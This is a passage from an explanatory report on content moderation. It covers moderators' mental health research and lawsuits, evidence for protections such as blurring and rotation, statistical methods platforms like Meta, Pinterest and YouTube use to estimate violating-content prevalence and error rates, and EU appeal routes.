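The best studies of moderators' mental health use questionnaires with established cut-offs. The CORE-10, for instance, has ten questions about the past week, on topics including anxiety, depression and trauma, and is scored from 0 to 40. Gauthier and colleagues also had trained interviewers assess some participants for clinical conditions, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed employees of the outsourcing company TaskUs over 18 months and measured burnout and secondary traumatic stress, symptoms that come from dealing with other people's trauma.

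| Study | Moderators | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 at one company | None | 24% had moderate to severe distress on the CORE-10 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 | None | 26% scored above a PTSD cut-off and 48% above a depression cut-off |
| Gauthier and colleagues, United States | 19 | 26 data labellers and technical-support workers | In interviews, 1 moderator had current PTSD and 3 had a current mood disorder, compared with none in the other group |
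| Savio and colleagues | 311, of whom 131 had data at the last point | None | Average burnout and secondary trauma stayed in the low range |

The studies by Spence and DeMarco and by Savio and colleagues are peer-reviewed journal articles, while the paper by Gauthier and colleagues is a preprint. All four samples have gaps, but together they make the problem hard to dismiss. About a third of Spence and DeMarco's participants scored at a level associated with clinical depression. Because 80% of the company's moderators answered, the result can't come mainly from unhappy people volunteering. An earlier anonymous survey that Spence and DeMarco cite found more distress, with 35% in the moderate-to-severe range. Its participants may have been more distressed because they had been in the job longer, over four years on average compared with less than two.

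The figures are weaker evidence of how many moderators have a clinical disorder. In the American sample, five of 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. Because the sample is so small, that one diagnosis is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 26%.

Of the moderators, 42% scored above the depression cut-off, compared with 31% of the comparison group of data labellers and support workers, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison workers were more likely to report hazardous drinking. Eleven of 19 moderators had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, compared with 7 of 26 comparison workers, but some may have had it before taking the job. Gauthier and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause because they did not assess anyone before the work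 began.

Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as far more severe than the comparison group's, by 1.5 standard deviations, but this result needs particular caution. They rated symptoms only in people whose experiences met the formal definition of trauma. All 19 moderators met that definition because of their work, but only one of the 26 people in the comparison group did, and the other 25 appear to have been counted as zeros in the average. The difference therefore reflects who met the definition as well as how severe their symptoms were. On the questionnaire, which both groups filled in, PTSD severity did not differ significantly.

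Of all 166 moderators in the international sample, 43 (26%) met criteria for likely PTSD. The paper's text gives the share as about half of the sample, but that is the share of the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma.

For comparison, 25% of members of a US task force on internet crimes against children reported high secondary traumatic stress, according to *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material*. Moderation may therefore affect people about as often as some police work does, although the studies used different measures.

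Surveys of current staff also miss people who have left. In a study of TaskUs moderators by researchers who all worked for the company, average secondary trauma barely changed, from 21.1 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50. However, the 180 moderators who didn't complete the last survey had started at about 21.8, while the 131 who did had started at 20.2, and their average rose by one point. Some of the 180 had joined too late to complete the last survey, so the study can't establish whether distress caused people to leave. Burnout also rose slightly, from 17.5 to 18.0, although the abstract describes it as a decline.

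Some people report better wellbeing as moderators than in their previous jobs. Half of the 89 people in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved from customer support to moderation said their wellbeing had improved.

### Diagnoses and court cases

In a diagnosis for a lawsuit, a clinician examines one person and gives an opinion on whether the work made that person ill. Marta Vizcaíno, the psychologist quoted by Onda Cero, has assessed about 150 moderators who worked on Meta and TikTok content, and reports many symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety and depression. Such assessments can be careful and correct, but they don't measure how common the illness is, as a survey would. For example, if 150 people from a workforce of 2,000 consulted lawyers and all of them were ill, the rate in the workforce could be 7.5% if nobody else was ill, or much higher if many others were.

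Spanish courts have linked moderation work to mental illness in at least one case. The High Court of Justice of Catalonia ruled in 2024 that a moderator's mental illness was a work accident, and Spain's Supreme Court made the ruling final in March 2026, according to Onda Cero's *Quart suïcidi d'un antic moderador de continguts de Meta*. Telus, which employed him, had argued that he was already vulnerable because he had received psychological care as a minor. The courts found his continued exposure to extreme violence at work decisive. They could separate his history from the effects of his job more directly than a survey can, but the ruling is based on one man's evidence.

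Selena Scola, a former contract moderator in the United States, sued Facebook in 2018 over psychological injuries from graphic content. Facebook agreed in 2020 to settle *Scola v. Facebook* for $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered more than 10,000 moderators, an average of at most about $5,200 each before lawyers' fees, though people with a diagnosis could claim more. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the work had caused the injuries. Spence and DeMarco mention the case as an example of why companies may keep their research on employees' health private. If they do, published studies may miss some of the best data.

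The Kenyan lawsuits demand more and are still undecided. Sama, a San Francisco company, provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa from Nairobi, according to Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued in 2022, alleging poor conditions, irregular pay and dismissal for trying to form a union. In 2023 about 185 others sued after Sama dismissed them. They allege that Majorel, the contractor that took over the work, refused to consider them for jobs. They describe watching videos of child abuse and killings for hours without enough access to counsellors, and are seeking $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million each.

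Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not try it because it had no operations in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 but overturned an order that would have suspended the dismissals and kept the moderators' salaries paid. A judge was due to rule on 12 February 2026 but postponed the decision, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. The court later ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about an affidavit she had filed for the company. This was a procedural step, though allAfrica called it a ruling in the moderators' favour. The case was back before the court on 19 October 2026, with the claims still unproven, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators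 sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

Sama has replied that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta maintains that Sama handled employment. In the separate Spanish dispute over layoffs, Meta's lawyer similarly called its relationship with the contractor "purely commercial". Under this division of responsibility, a contractor can be responsible for a reviewer's health while having little control over what the platform sends to the queue. Campaigners now want to change this. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

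### Which protections have evidence behind them

Blurring and greyscale have the most encouraging results. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (2018) proposed an early experiment in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, would judge a mixture of blurred and clear pictures. Later experiments, summarised in *HateBuffer* (2025), found that blurring pictures or removing their colour led to more positive emotions without making moderators less accurate. Distress fell further when moderators could uncover parts of a blurred picture as needed. For videos, blurring and greyscale kept accuracy close to normal, and participants found that turning the footage into a cartoon reduced negative feelings.

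Meta's review tool lets moderators blur images or see them in black and white. It matters that blurring is optional because some decisions depend on details it hides, such as a person's apparent age or a flag in the background. Repeatedly removing the blur would take time, and moderators with strict time targets might turn the feature off. Savio and colleagues write that such tools kept work efficient in earlier studies, but a short experiment can't establish whether they prevent illness over years.

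Meta's tool also lets reviewers mute the sound, but the experiments summarized in *HateBuffer* altered pictures, not soundtracks, so the effect of muting remains unclear. It could plausibly help, since screams may be as disturbing as images. But muting would also hide threats, slurs and chants, so reviewers would need a transcript or have to turn the sound back on for some videos.

*Rotation* means moving people between disturbing queues and easier work. Gauthier and colleagues suggest breaks from moderation lasting weeks or months, but did not test them. Spence and DeMarco's results support rotation indirectly. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, while those who saw it less than once a month scored no lower than the weekly or monthly group. If this pattern is causal, five people each spending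 one day a week on the worst queue would be better than one person working on it every day. But the groups may differ in other ways, and rotation reduces expertise. It is also nearly impossible for a language with only one or two reviewers.

Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between hours of distressing content and symptoms. This doesn't contradict Spence and DeMarco, because most of Gauthier's participants spent about four hours or less a day on such material, perhaps due to employers' exposure limits. Hardly any spent eight hours, so the study couldn't measure the harm of doing so. Stricter limits require more staff. If the worst queues need 600 hours of review a day, a three-hour limit requires 200 people, while a six-hour limit requires 100.

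Some employers might instead try to reduce the harm during breaks. *Awe Versus Aww* (2022) set out to test whether looking at cute or awe-inspiring pictures in breaks would help during a simulated 45-minute moderation shift. Savio and colleagues report that experienced moderators in a study of this kind ended with higher perceived stress. Its researchers thought that cheerful pictures no longer helped these moderators because long exposure had worn down their capacity for compassion.

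Companies mention counselling more often than any other protection, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their distress was not significantly lower. This comparison could hide a benefit, because people in worse condition may be more likely to seek help. About 61% of all participants said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. Those who worried about confidentiality had much higher distress, perhaps because they did not trust their employer or because distress made them warier. In either case, a counsellor who reports to the contractor's managers will find it harder to win moderators' trust.

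*When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that moderators in other studies avoided counsellors because they feared traumatising the counsellors or wanted to leave work at work. The review also describes a survey in which talking to colleagues was associated with less distress. Gauthier and colleagues found that international moderators who had told more people about their job had fewer symptoms. Both results suggest that working in teams may help and strict secrecy rules may do harm, although people who feel well may also find it easier to talk. TaskUs gave its moderators regular sessions in coping skills during paid time, and 80% to 90% attended. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether symptoms were low because of the sessions or because TaskUs screens applicants for resilience.

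*Higher pay* has good arguments for it, but none of these studies tested it directly. In Gauthier and colleagues' survey, about 79% of the international moderators earned $30,000 a year or less, while 58% of the American ones earned at least $90,000. Almost the same share of each group scored above the PTSD cut-off (25.9% of the international moderators and 26.3% of the Americans). Pay may still matter, since the groups' countries, employers and living costs all differed, but a high salary evidently doesn't make the material harmless. Higher pay can keep experienced reviewers in the job, which should help accuracy, though it may also keep people in a job that is making them ill. It can also pay for treatment that contract workers otherwise struggle to afford.

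### Why better software can make the job harder

As classifiers and ranking improve, more of the posts that reach reviewers are ambiguous or severe. This makes each review more useful to the platform, but reviewers lose the easy posts that used to give them a break from the hard ones.

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 posts a day. Easy posts take 15 seconds each, and reviewers get 99% of them right. Hard posts, which are ambiguous or disturbing, take a minute each, and reviewers get 80% right. The platform then improves its software, which changes the mix of easy and hard posts.

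| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy posts | 800 | 300 |
| Hard posts | 200 | 700 |
| Average time per post | 24 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 86% |

The reviewers are as good as before, but they now look slow and careless. If the contract still requires 95% accuracy and 1,000 posts a day, they can meet it only by rushing or by choosing the decision they expect the auditor to make. They also see three and a half times as many hard posts, so a counselling programme designed for the old mix of posts may no longer be enough.

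Software can also reduce exposure. Hash matching spares reviewers from seeing the same abuse video hundreds of times, and language models could take over some of the worst queues entirely. The net effect will vary between platforms. At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators most commonly encountered distressing content less than once a month, but 29% encountered it every day. An average for the whole workforce would hide that 29%, so a platform needs to track each reviewer's exposure. It should also recalculate time and accuracy targets whenever it changes a threshold or a ranking, using posts of similar difficulty from before and after the change.

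## Measuring what the review missed

Audits of reviewers' decisions can find mistakes only on posts that reached a reviewer. They miss violating posts that scored low and that nobody reported, and so do the figures that platforms publicise most. In October 2026, for example, Meta announced that it had acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of the year. It had found over 97% of these items before anyone reported them, according to The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026).

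### Why removal counts and proactive rates are not enough

The same number of removals could mean that Meta caught nearly all such items, if users posted 34 million, or about one in nine, if they posted 300 million. Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026) raises this objection to another of Meta's figures, the 5.5 million advertisements it removed in the same period. That count also doesn't establish how long the advertisements were visible or how many people saw them. Counts can change after publication. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the company raised its figure for comments removed from YouTube in the third quarter of 2023 by 51 million, to 894 million, because of bugs in its reporting system.

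The 97% is a proactive rate, which Meta defines as the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before people reported it. Like the 63% that Facebook reported for Myanmar, it leaves out whatever nobody found. Suppose users post 1,000 violating items. Software finds and removes 97, and user reports lead to the removal of 3 more. The proactive rate is 97%, although 900 items stay up. If the platform hid its reporting button and nobody reported anything, the rate would rise to 100%, and 903 items would stay up.

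A falling proactive rate is just as hard to interpret. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* noted that Meta's rate for bullying and harassment had fallen 20% over three quarters of 2025, and concluded that users were seeing more violating content. That may be true, but Meta had just decided to rely more on user reports for lesser violations, which would lower the rate even if users saw no more bullying than before.

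User reports can't measure what the review missed either. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the measurement system at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, and find that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports across Pinterest's policies. A better classifier would find more violations, but a platform would still need another way to learn what that classifier missed.

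Platforms can measure what review missed by sampling all posts at random. A post's chance of selection then doesn't depend on whether software or users noticed it, so the sample contains undetected violations in proportion to how common they are. Facebook said in 2019 that in some cases posts nobody had detected or reported accounted for more of the exposure to harmful content than posts it had caught late.

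### Estimating prevalence from random views

To estimate prevalence, a platform draws views at random from its logs, has people label the post shown in each one, and calculates the share of views that went to violating posts. This estimates

prevalence = sum of (views of each post × its label) ÷ sum of all views,

where the label is 1 if the post broke the rule and 0 if it did not.

The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on how many violations the sample contains. The standard error, or typical chance error, is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of that number. With 100 violations, it is 10% of the estimate, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 20% of the estimate on either side. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* gives the same rule for YouTube, which needs roughly 100 positive labels for a relative error of at most 20%.

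If 0.1% of views are of violating content, finding 100 of them takes about 100,000 labels. At 0.01%, it takes a million. A reviewer who labels 133 posts a day would need about 750 working days for the first sample and 7,500 for the second. The same 100,000 labels would be enough for a platform with a billion views or a trillion, but each separate estimate needs its own sample. Separately estimating a violation that accounts for 0.01% of views in each of 80 languages would take 80 million labels, equal to 40 days of all Meta's reviews at the rate it reported in 2021.

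Small samples often contain no violations of the rarer policies, as Liu found at YouTube. The platform can then estimate only an upper limit on prevalence. If 10,000 random views include no violation, it can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below 0.03%. Meta publishes such limits for rare violations, and warns that small changes in them may not reflect any real change in prevalence.

The result also depends on which views the platform includes. Meta samples the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views and leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. It counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen. If any part of the post breaks a rule, the view counts as violating, even if that part was off screen. For violent posts that Meta later covers with a warning, it counts the views from before the warning.

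Meta measures fake accounts differently, as a share of monthly active accounts, because it assumes fake accounts can do harm without anyone viewing them. Social Media Today put Meta's estimate at about 4% of more than 3 billion accounts.

### Sampling risky posts more often

A platform can use fewer labels if it samples suspicious posts more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a classifier puts 1% of views in a risky group, where 9% are violating, and the other 99% in a low-risk group, where 0.01% are violating. The overall prevalence is 0.0999%. The platform can label 10,000 views and considers three ways to choose them.

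| Labels from the risky group | Labels from the low-risk group | Violations it can expect to find | Standard error, relative to prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 (plain random sample) | About 9,900 | 10 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 181 | 13% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 810 | 31% |

With the second method, the platform might find 180 violations in the risky group and one in the low-risk group. Dividing 181 by 10,000 would give a prevalence of 1.8%, which is 18 times too high. The correction gives each violation a weight *p/q*, where *p* is its group's share of all views and *q* is the group's share of the sample. In Liu's notation, the estimate is

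(1/*n*) × sum of (label × *p/q*),

where *n* is the number of labels. A violation from the risky group has a weight of 0.01/0.2, or 0.05, and one from the low-risk group a weight of 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24. The estimate is (180 × 0.05 + 1 × 1.24) ÷ 10,000, or 0.102%. A plain random sample would need about 61,000 labels to be equally precise.

The third method finds the most violations, but its estimate is hardly better than one from plain random sampling. Each violation in the low-risk group has a weight of 9.9, so finding one would about double the estimate. Liu shows that the best sampling rate per view is proportional to the square root of the probability of a violation. In this example, a view in the risky group is 900 times as likely to be violating, so the platform should sample it 30 times as often, which would put about 23% of the labels in the risky group.

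The sample can still miss violations that the classifier scores low. If past samples found no violations among low-scoring videos, a simple method will estimate their violation rate at zero and stop sampling them. One remedy Liu describes is to draw between 10% and 50% of the sample in proportion to views alone. This also caps each weight at 10 when the share is 10%, and at 2 when it is 50%.

Unfinished labels also cause bias. If a reviewer needs extra steps to confirm a violation, violating videos will be overrepresented among those not yet labeled, and a figure calculated too early will be too low. No weighting can correct this, so Liu recommends waiting until few labels are missing.

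### How labelling mistakes distort the result

The calculations so far assume that every label is right. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and labellers recognise 90% of violations and mislabel 0.1% of harmless posts. In a million views, they correctly label 900 of the 1,000 violating ones but also mark 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones as violating. The measured prevalence is then 1,899 in a million, or about 0.19%, which is nearly twice the true figure even though 99.9% of the labels are correct.

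A larger sample doesn't help, because it only brings the estimate closer to 0.19%. Mistakes on harmless posts distort the estimate most because harmless posts are so much more common than violations. If the labellers recognised only 50% of violations, the measured prevalence would fall to 0.15%, which is closer to the truth even though the labelling is worse. If they mislabelled 5% of harmless posts, as the more careful of the two reviewers in the previous section's example did, the measured prevalence would be about 5%.

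Labelling errors also distort trends. If true prevalence doubled to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise by only 47%, from 0.19% to 0.28%. If nothing on the platform changed but training halved the rate at which labellers mislabelled harmless posts, the measured rate would fall by 26%.

A platform that knows its labellers' error rates can correct for them. Dobi and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen formula from medical screening:

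true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*),

where *f* is the share of harmless posts that labellers mark as violating and *r* is the share of violations they recognise. In the example, this gives (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. But a small error in *f* can spoil the correction. If the platform believed that *f* was 0.15%, it would arrive at a prevalence of 0.04%. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within about 20%, it would have to check around 100,000 harmless posts, as many as it needed to estimate prevalence in the first place.

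Experts could partly correct the estimate with less work by rechecking only the views that labellers mark as violating. In a sample of 100,000 views with the original error rates, labellers would mark about 190. Experts would reject the 100 that are harmless and keep the 90 real violations, giving an estimate of 0.09%, only a tenth below the true rate of 0.1%. Finding the ten violations the labellers missed would mean rechecking nearly all of the other 99,810 views.

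### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest used to measure prevalence monthly or quarterly with human labels, but for over a year it has done so daily with LLMs. The system that Dobi and colleagues describe starts with every Pin, Pinterest's term for a post, that had at least one view that day. It gives each Pin a weight equal to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety classifiers, plus a small constant so that low-scoring Pins can still be selected. Pins without a score yet get a typical one, so that new material isn't left out. The system then uses these weights to draw a random sample.

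An LLM receives each sampled Pin along with the written policy and returns a label, a short reason and a level of confidence. The system then divides each Pin's contribution by its probability of selection, which cancels the effect of the risk scores on the estimate. It uses the labels only for measurement, not to remove Pins. One sample can also provide estimates by country, age of the content or where on the service people saw it.

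| Policy area | Labels per day | Increase in the share of violating Pins sampled, compared with weighting by views alone | Smallest change Pinterest can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times | 5.0% |

The last column is relative to the area's average prevalence and appears to apply to comparisons between weekly averages. Dobi and colleagues consider their formula for such comparisons a best case because it assumes each day's errors are independent. In many policy areas, most day-to-day variation comes from labelling decisions and changes in what people post, so more labels would not remove it.

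A simulation of 300,000 invented items tested how strongly the sample should favour risky posts. Weighting by the classifier's score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with weighting by views alone. Weighting by the fourth power of the score produced a sample in which 20% of items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few low-scoring violations carried enormous weights, as in the example with 9,000 risky views. Making the classifier much worse widened the interval by 63% but left the estimates correct on average, so an outdated classifier makes the measurement less precise without biasing it.

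LLM labels cost about 95% less than human ones and arrive within a day instead of days or weeks. Before Pinterest publishes a new metric internally, it compares the LLM's labels with the majority decision of three people and tests the LLM on a "gold set" labelled by policy experts. After launch, Pinterest has people label a random part of each day's sample and repeats the gold-set test with fresh examples.

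Dobi and colleagues conclude that the LLM performs on par with human review. They compare it with a single trained reviewer who is not a policy expert, which is a modest standard because a majority vote of three such reviewers did better. In two policy areas, a majority vote of three LLM answers came within 1.8 and 0.6 points of the single reviewer on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Individual models differed much more. In area A, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more of the violations than the reviewer, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer. Switching models could therefore substantially change measured prevalence.

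Mislabelling harmless Pins matters more when violations are rare. In area A, the single reviewer wrongly marked 2.7 percentage points more of the harmless items than the LLM vote did, so the reviewer was wrong on at least 2.7% of them. With that error rate on ordinary views, a true prevalence of 0.1% would measure as nearly 3%. The published figures are hard to use for a correction because the gold set may contain many more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, and its error rates would then be too high. This is a good reason to estimate error rates from the daily sample as well, as Pinterest does.

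Pinterest normally reports its estimate uncorrected. It corrects the estimate with the Rogan–Gladen formula when the share of harmless Pins mislabelled reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the difference between LLM and human labels is large enough to look like a real trend. If measured prevalence is 0.1%, the first condition is met at a mislabelling rate of 0.01%. Showing that the rate is lower than that would require checking about 30,000 harmless Pins and finding none mislabelled. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence and error rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how close it comes to this limit.

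Even at these prices, Pinterest can't afford a separate LLM-labelled sample for every test of a new feature. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) explains that each version of the feature and each group of users would need its own labelling job. Pinterest instead uses a labelled sample to work out how often posts with a given classifier score break the rule, then applies those rates to the much larger set of posts that users saw.

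### Meta's two error rates

Meta reported that about one in ten removals on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025 was a mistake, and that these mistakes made up less than one in 1,000 of all items produced. The second rate is much lower because it is a share of everything produced, of which Meta removed less than 1%.

A user whose photograph was removed needs the first figure, because it estimates the chance that the removal was wrong. The second figure would look good for almost any platform. If a platform removed 0.09% of its users' posts and every removal was a mistake, it could still say that it had wrongly removed fewer than one post in 1,000. A tiny percentage can also amount to a large number of people. Nightingale reported 52.7 million mistakes for the two services that quarter, which is more than half a million a day.

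The one-in-ten figure can also be misleading because it averages very different rules. Suppose a platform removes 900 posts for spam with 99% precision and 100 posts for hate speech with 20% precision. Its overall precision is 91%, even though 80% of its hate speech removals are wrong. Meta's averages for the first half of 2026, about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, don't show how precision varied between rules or languages.

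Meta estimates precision by labeling a sample of the items it removed or otherwise acted on, sometimes using double review. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the measurement covers most enforcement actions but not yet all of them. A quarterly average can also hide short failures. In the fourth quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period".

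Neither error rate counts harmful posts that stayed up, so to judge whether Meta misses too many, outsiders have to use its prevalence figures.

### When prevalence moves because the labelling changed

Meta has attributed several recent changes in its prevalence figures more to labelling than to changes in what people saw. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training of the people who label samples. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and that of bullying rose on Facebook. Meta said this was largely due to changes in reviewer training and workflows. It gave the same reason the next quarter, when nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%.

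The explanation is plausible, since the example of labelling mistakes shows how easily small changes in error rates change the result. But it also means the earlier figures were wrong. If the new Instagram labels are right and nothing else changed, the old ones missed about a third of the views of nudity. When Meta says prevalence has stayed stable, readers need to know whether the labelling stayed the same too.

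Meta said in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI tools to measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed the fall to LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement. That may be correct, but if the measurement method changed at about the same time, readers can't tell from the published percentages how much of the fall came from better enforcement and how much from the new method.

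If similar LLMs remove posts and label the sample, they may overlook the same coded insult or disguised nude image. The platform would then leave the post up and also record it as harmless. A random check by people who don't see the model's answer would catch some of these cases. To separate the effect of a new labelling method from changes on the platform, Meta could also label one old sample with the old and new methods and publish both results.

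### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube publishes a single rate, which estimates the share of views that come from videos violating any of its rules except those on spam. YouTube introduced the rate in 2021 in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, it fell from 0.63–0.72% in the fourth quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the fourth quarter of 2024.

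*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains how YouTube draws the sample. YouTube divides views into five groups, four by classifier score and one for videos without a score, and has people label thousands of sampled views a day. It adjusts each group's share of the sample daily, using violation rates from the previous 90 days. It waits 14 days after a quarter ends before calculating the result, to allow time for corrections.

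Barnett tested the design on an invented population in which 0.2% of views were of content that broke the rules. With 4,000 labels a day, the daily estimate had a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, more than a quarter of the true value, so a single day's figure would be little use. Averaging over 91 days gives a margin of error of about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube reported at the time. Sampling error is therefore too small to explain the long decline.

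Other changes could still explain part of it. The rate halved between the second and third quarters of 2021, from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%. Google says it keeps improving its method, but its table doesn't explain this drop and its change log has no entry for 2021. YouTube's rules also change. In early 2025, YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling, which slightly raised the rate because more videos counted as violating. The rate also rests on YouTube's own decisions about what breaks its rules, as Firstpost's *YouTube discloses new 'Violative View Rate' metric* (2021) pointed out when the figure first appeared.

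YouTube's rate for nearly all violations is lower than Facebook's rate for violent content alone, but this doesn't show that YouTube is safer, because the companies have different rules and count views differently. YouTube counts a view only if someone watches a video for at least a moment, while Facebook counts one when a post appears on the screen.

### Facebook's internal estimates of hate speech recall

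Prevalence still doesn't measure the share of violations that a platform catches. In October 2021, the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook estimates of that share, from documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. In 2019, a senior engineer had estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5%. That team also estimated that the systems removed 0.6% of the content that violated Facebook's rules on violence and incitement.

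Meanwhile, Facebook was saying publicly that, of the hate speech it removed, it found more than 97% before anyone reported it. The two claims are compatible because the 97% figure excludes the hate speech Facebook missed. But someone who read only the public figure could easily have believed that Facebook was catching nearly all hate speech.

Facebook replied that the internal percentages covered only automated removals and ignored other measures, such as showing posts to fewer people. Guy Rosen, then its vice-president of integrity, argued that the figure that mattered was prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech. Prevalence was about 0.05% and had fallen by almost half in nine months.

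The reply has some merit, because prevalence reflects demotion and removals that follow user reports, and it measures what people saw more directly than a share of removals does. But at a prevalence of 0.05%, Facebook could have prevented one in twenty hateful views or nineteen in twenty, depending on how many there would have been without moderation. The fall by half is stronger evidence that something improved, provided labelling stayed consistent. Neither the level of prevalence nor its fall refutes the internal estimates of what automated removal achieved.

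Estimating recall also requires a random sample, because the platform has to add the violations it missed to those it caught. Facebook reported a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation in the EU in late 2025. Comparing this figure with the earlier 3–5% is not a sound way to measure progress, because the newer figure covers many kinds of violation and may count items instead of views.

### What outside auditors can check

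Barnett's review of YouTube illustrates what an outsider can and can't establish. Google commissioned and paid for it. Barnett read internal documents, interviewed staff and concluded that the method was statistically sound. But he had no access to the underlying data or code. He also did not assess the quality of the labels, though he thought frequent errors unlikely because of YouTube's training and audits. He could therefore confirm only that the method, as described, would give a good estimate if YouTube followed it and its reviewers were right.

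An auditor with access to the view logs could draw a fresh random sample, check which parts of the service and which languages it leaves out, and give the posts to independent labellers who don't know the platform's answers. They could also recheck every view the platform labelled as violating, which would take little work, and a random selection of the rest. Platforms would have to keep the sampled posts, their selection probabilities and the version of the policy in force. Pinterest already stores most of this for each daily run, so the audit should be technically feasible.

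Researchers without access to the logs have to use whatever posts they can collect. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) measured the prevalence of misinformation on six large platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It used one definition throughout, which makes its comparisons fairer than those based on the companies' own figures. The results were consistent over two periods, and Science Feedback takes this as evidence that they reflect lasting features of the platforms and not noise. The consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a bias in how researchers collect posts could also produce the same result twice.

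Other outside researchers run an existing classifier on a large collection of posts and correct its output with a small labelled sample. Wu and Resnick (2024) used this approach in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* to estimate that 12.9% of comments on news topics were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. They labelled comments from August 2021 and extrapolated to each week of 2022, which requires an assumption about what stayed the same between the two periods.

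The choice of assumption can change the estimated prevalence. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic in the first month, and the classifier flags 90% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones, which is 13.5% of all comments. Later it flags 18%. If flagged and unflagged comments are each as likely to be toxic as before, prevalence has risen to 13%. If instead the classifier still flags the same shares of toxic and harmless comments, prevalence has risen to 15%. Finding out which assumption is right requires new labels.

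European law now requires some outside checking. The EU's code of conduct on disinformation has been part of the DSA framework since July 2025, and independent auditors check every year whether platforms keep their commitments under it, as Medienmanager reports. An auditor can confirm that a platform published the figures it promised without testing whether they are right. Testing a prevalence figure would require access to the sampled posts and people qualified to label them again.

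## Correcting mistakes through appeals

Reviewing a random sample of decisions lets a platform estimate how often it is wrong, but it leaves nearly all the mistakes in place. Appeals correct some of them by sending reviewers to decisions that somebody disputes. Software chooses most of the items that people review first, but users choose which ones people review again, and they often know something about the item that the first reviewer did not.

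### From internal complaint to court

A user in the EU who disagrees with a decision has up to four places to take it.

| Stage | Who decides | Does a person look at the item? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | The platform | The DSA forbids deciding by automation alone | The platform must reverse an unjustified decision |
| Out-of-court dispute body | An independent body with a certificate from a national regulator | At Appeals Centre Europe, yes, if it can get the item | Not binding, but the platform must engage in good faith |
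| Oversight Board (Meta only) | Board members, in the few cases they select | Yes | Binding for the item in question |
| Court | A judge | Yes | Binding |

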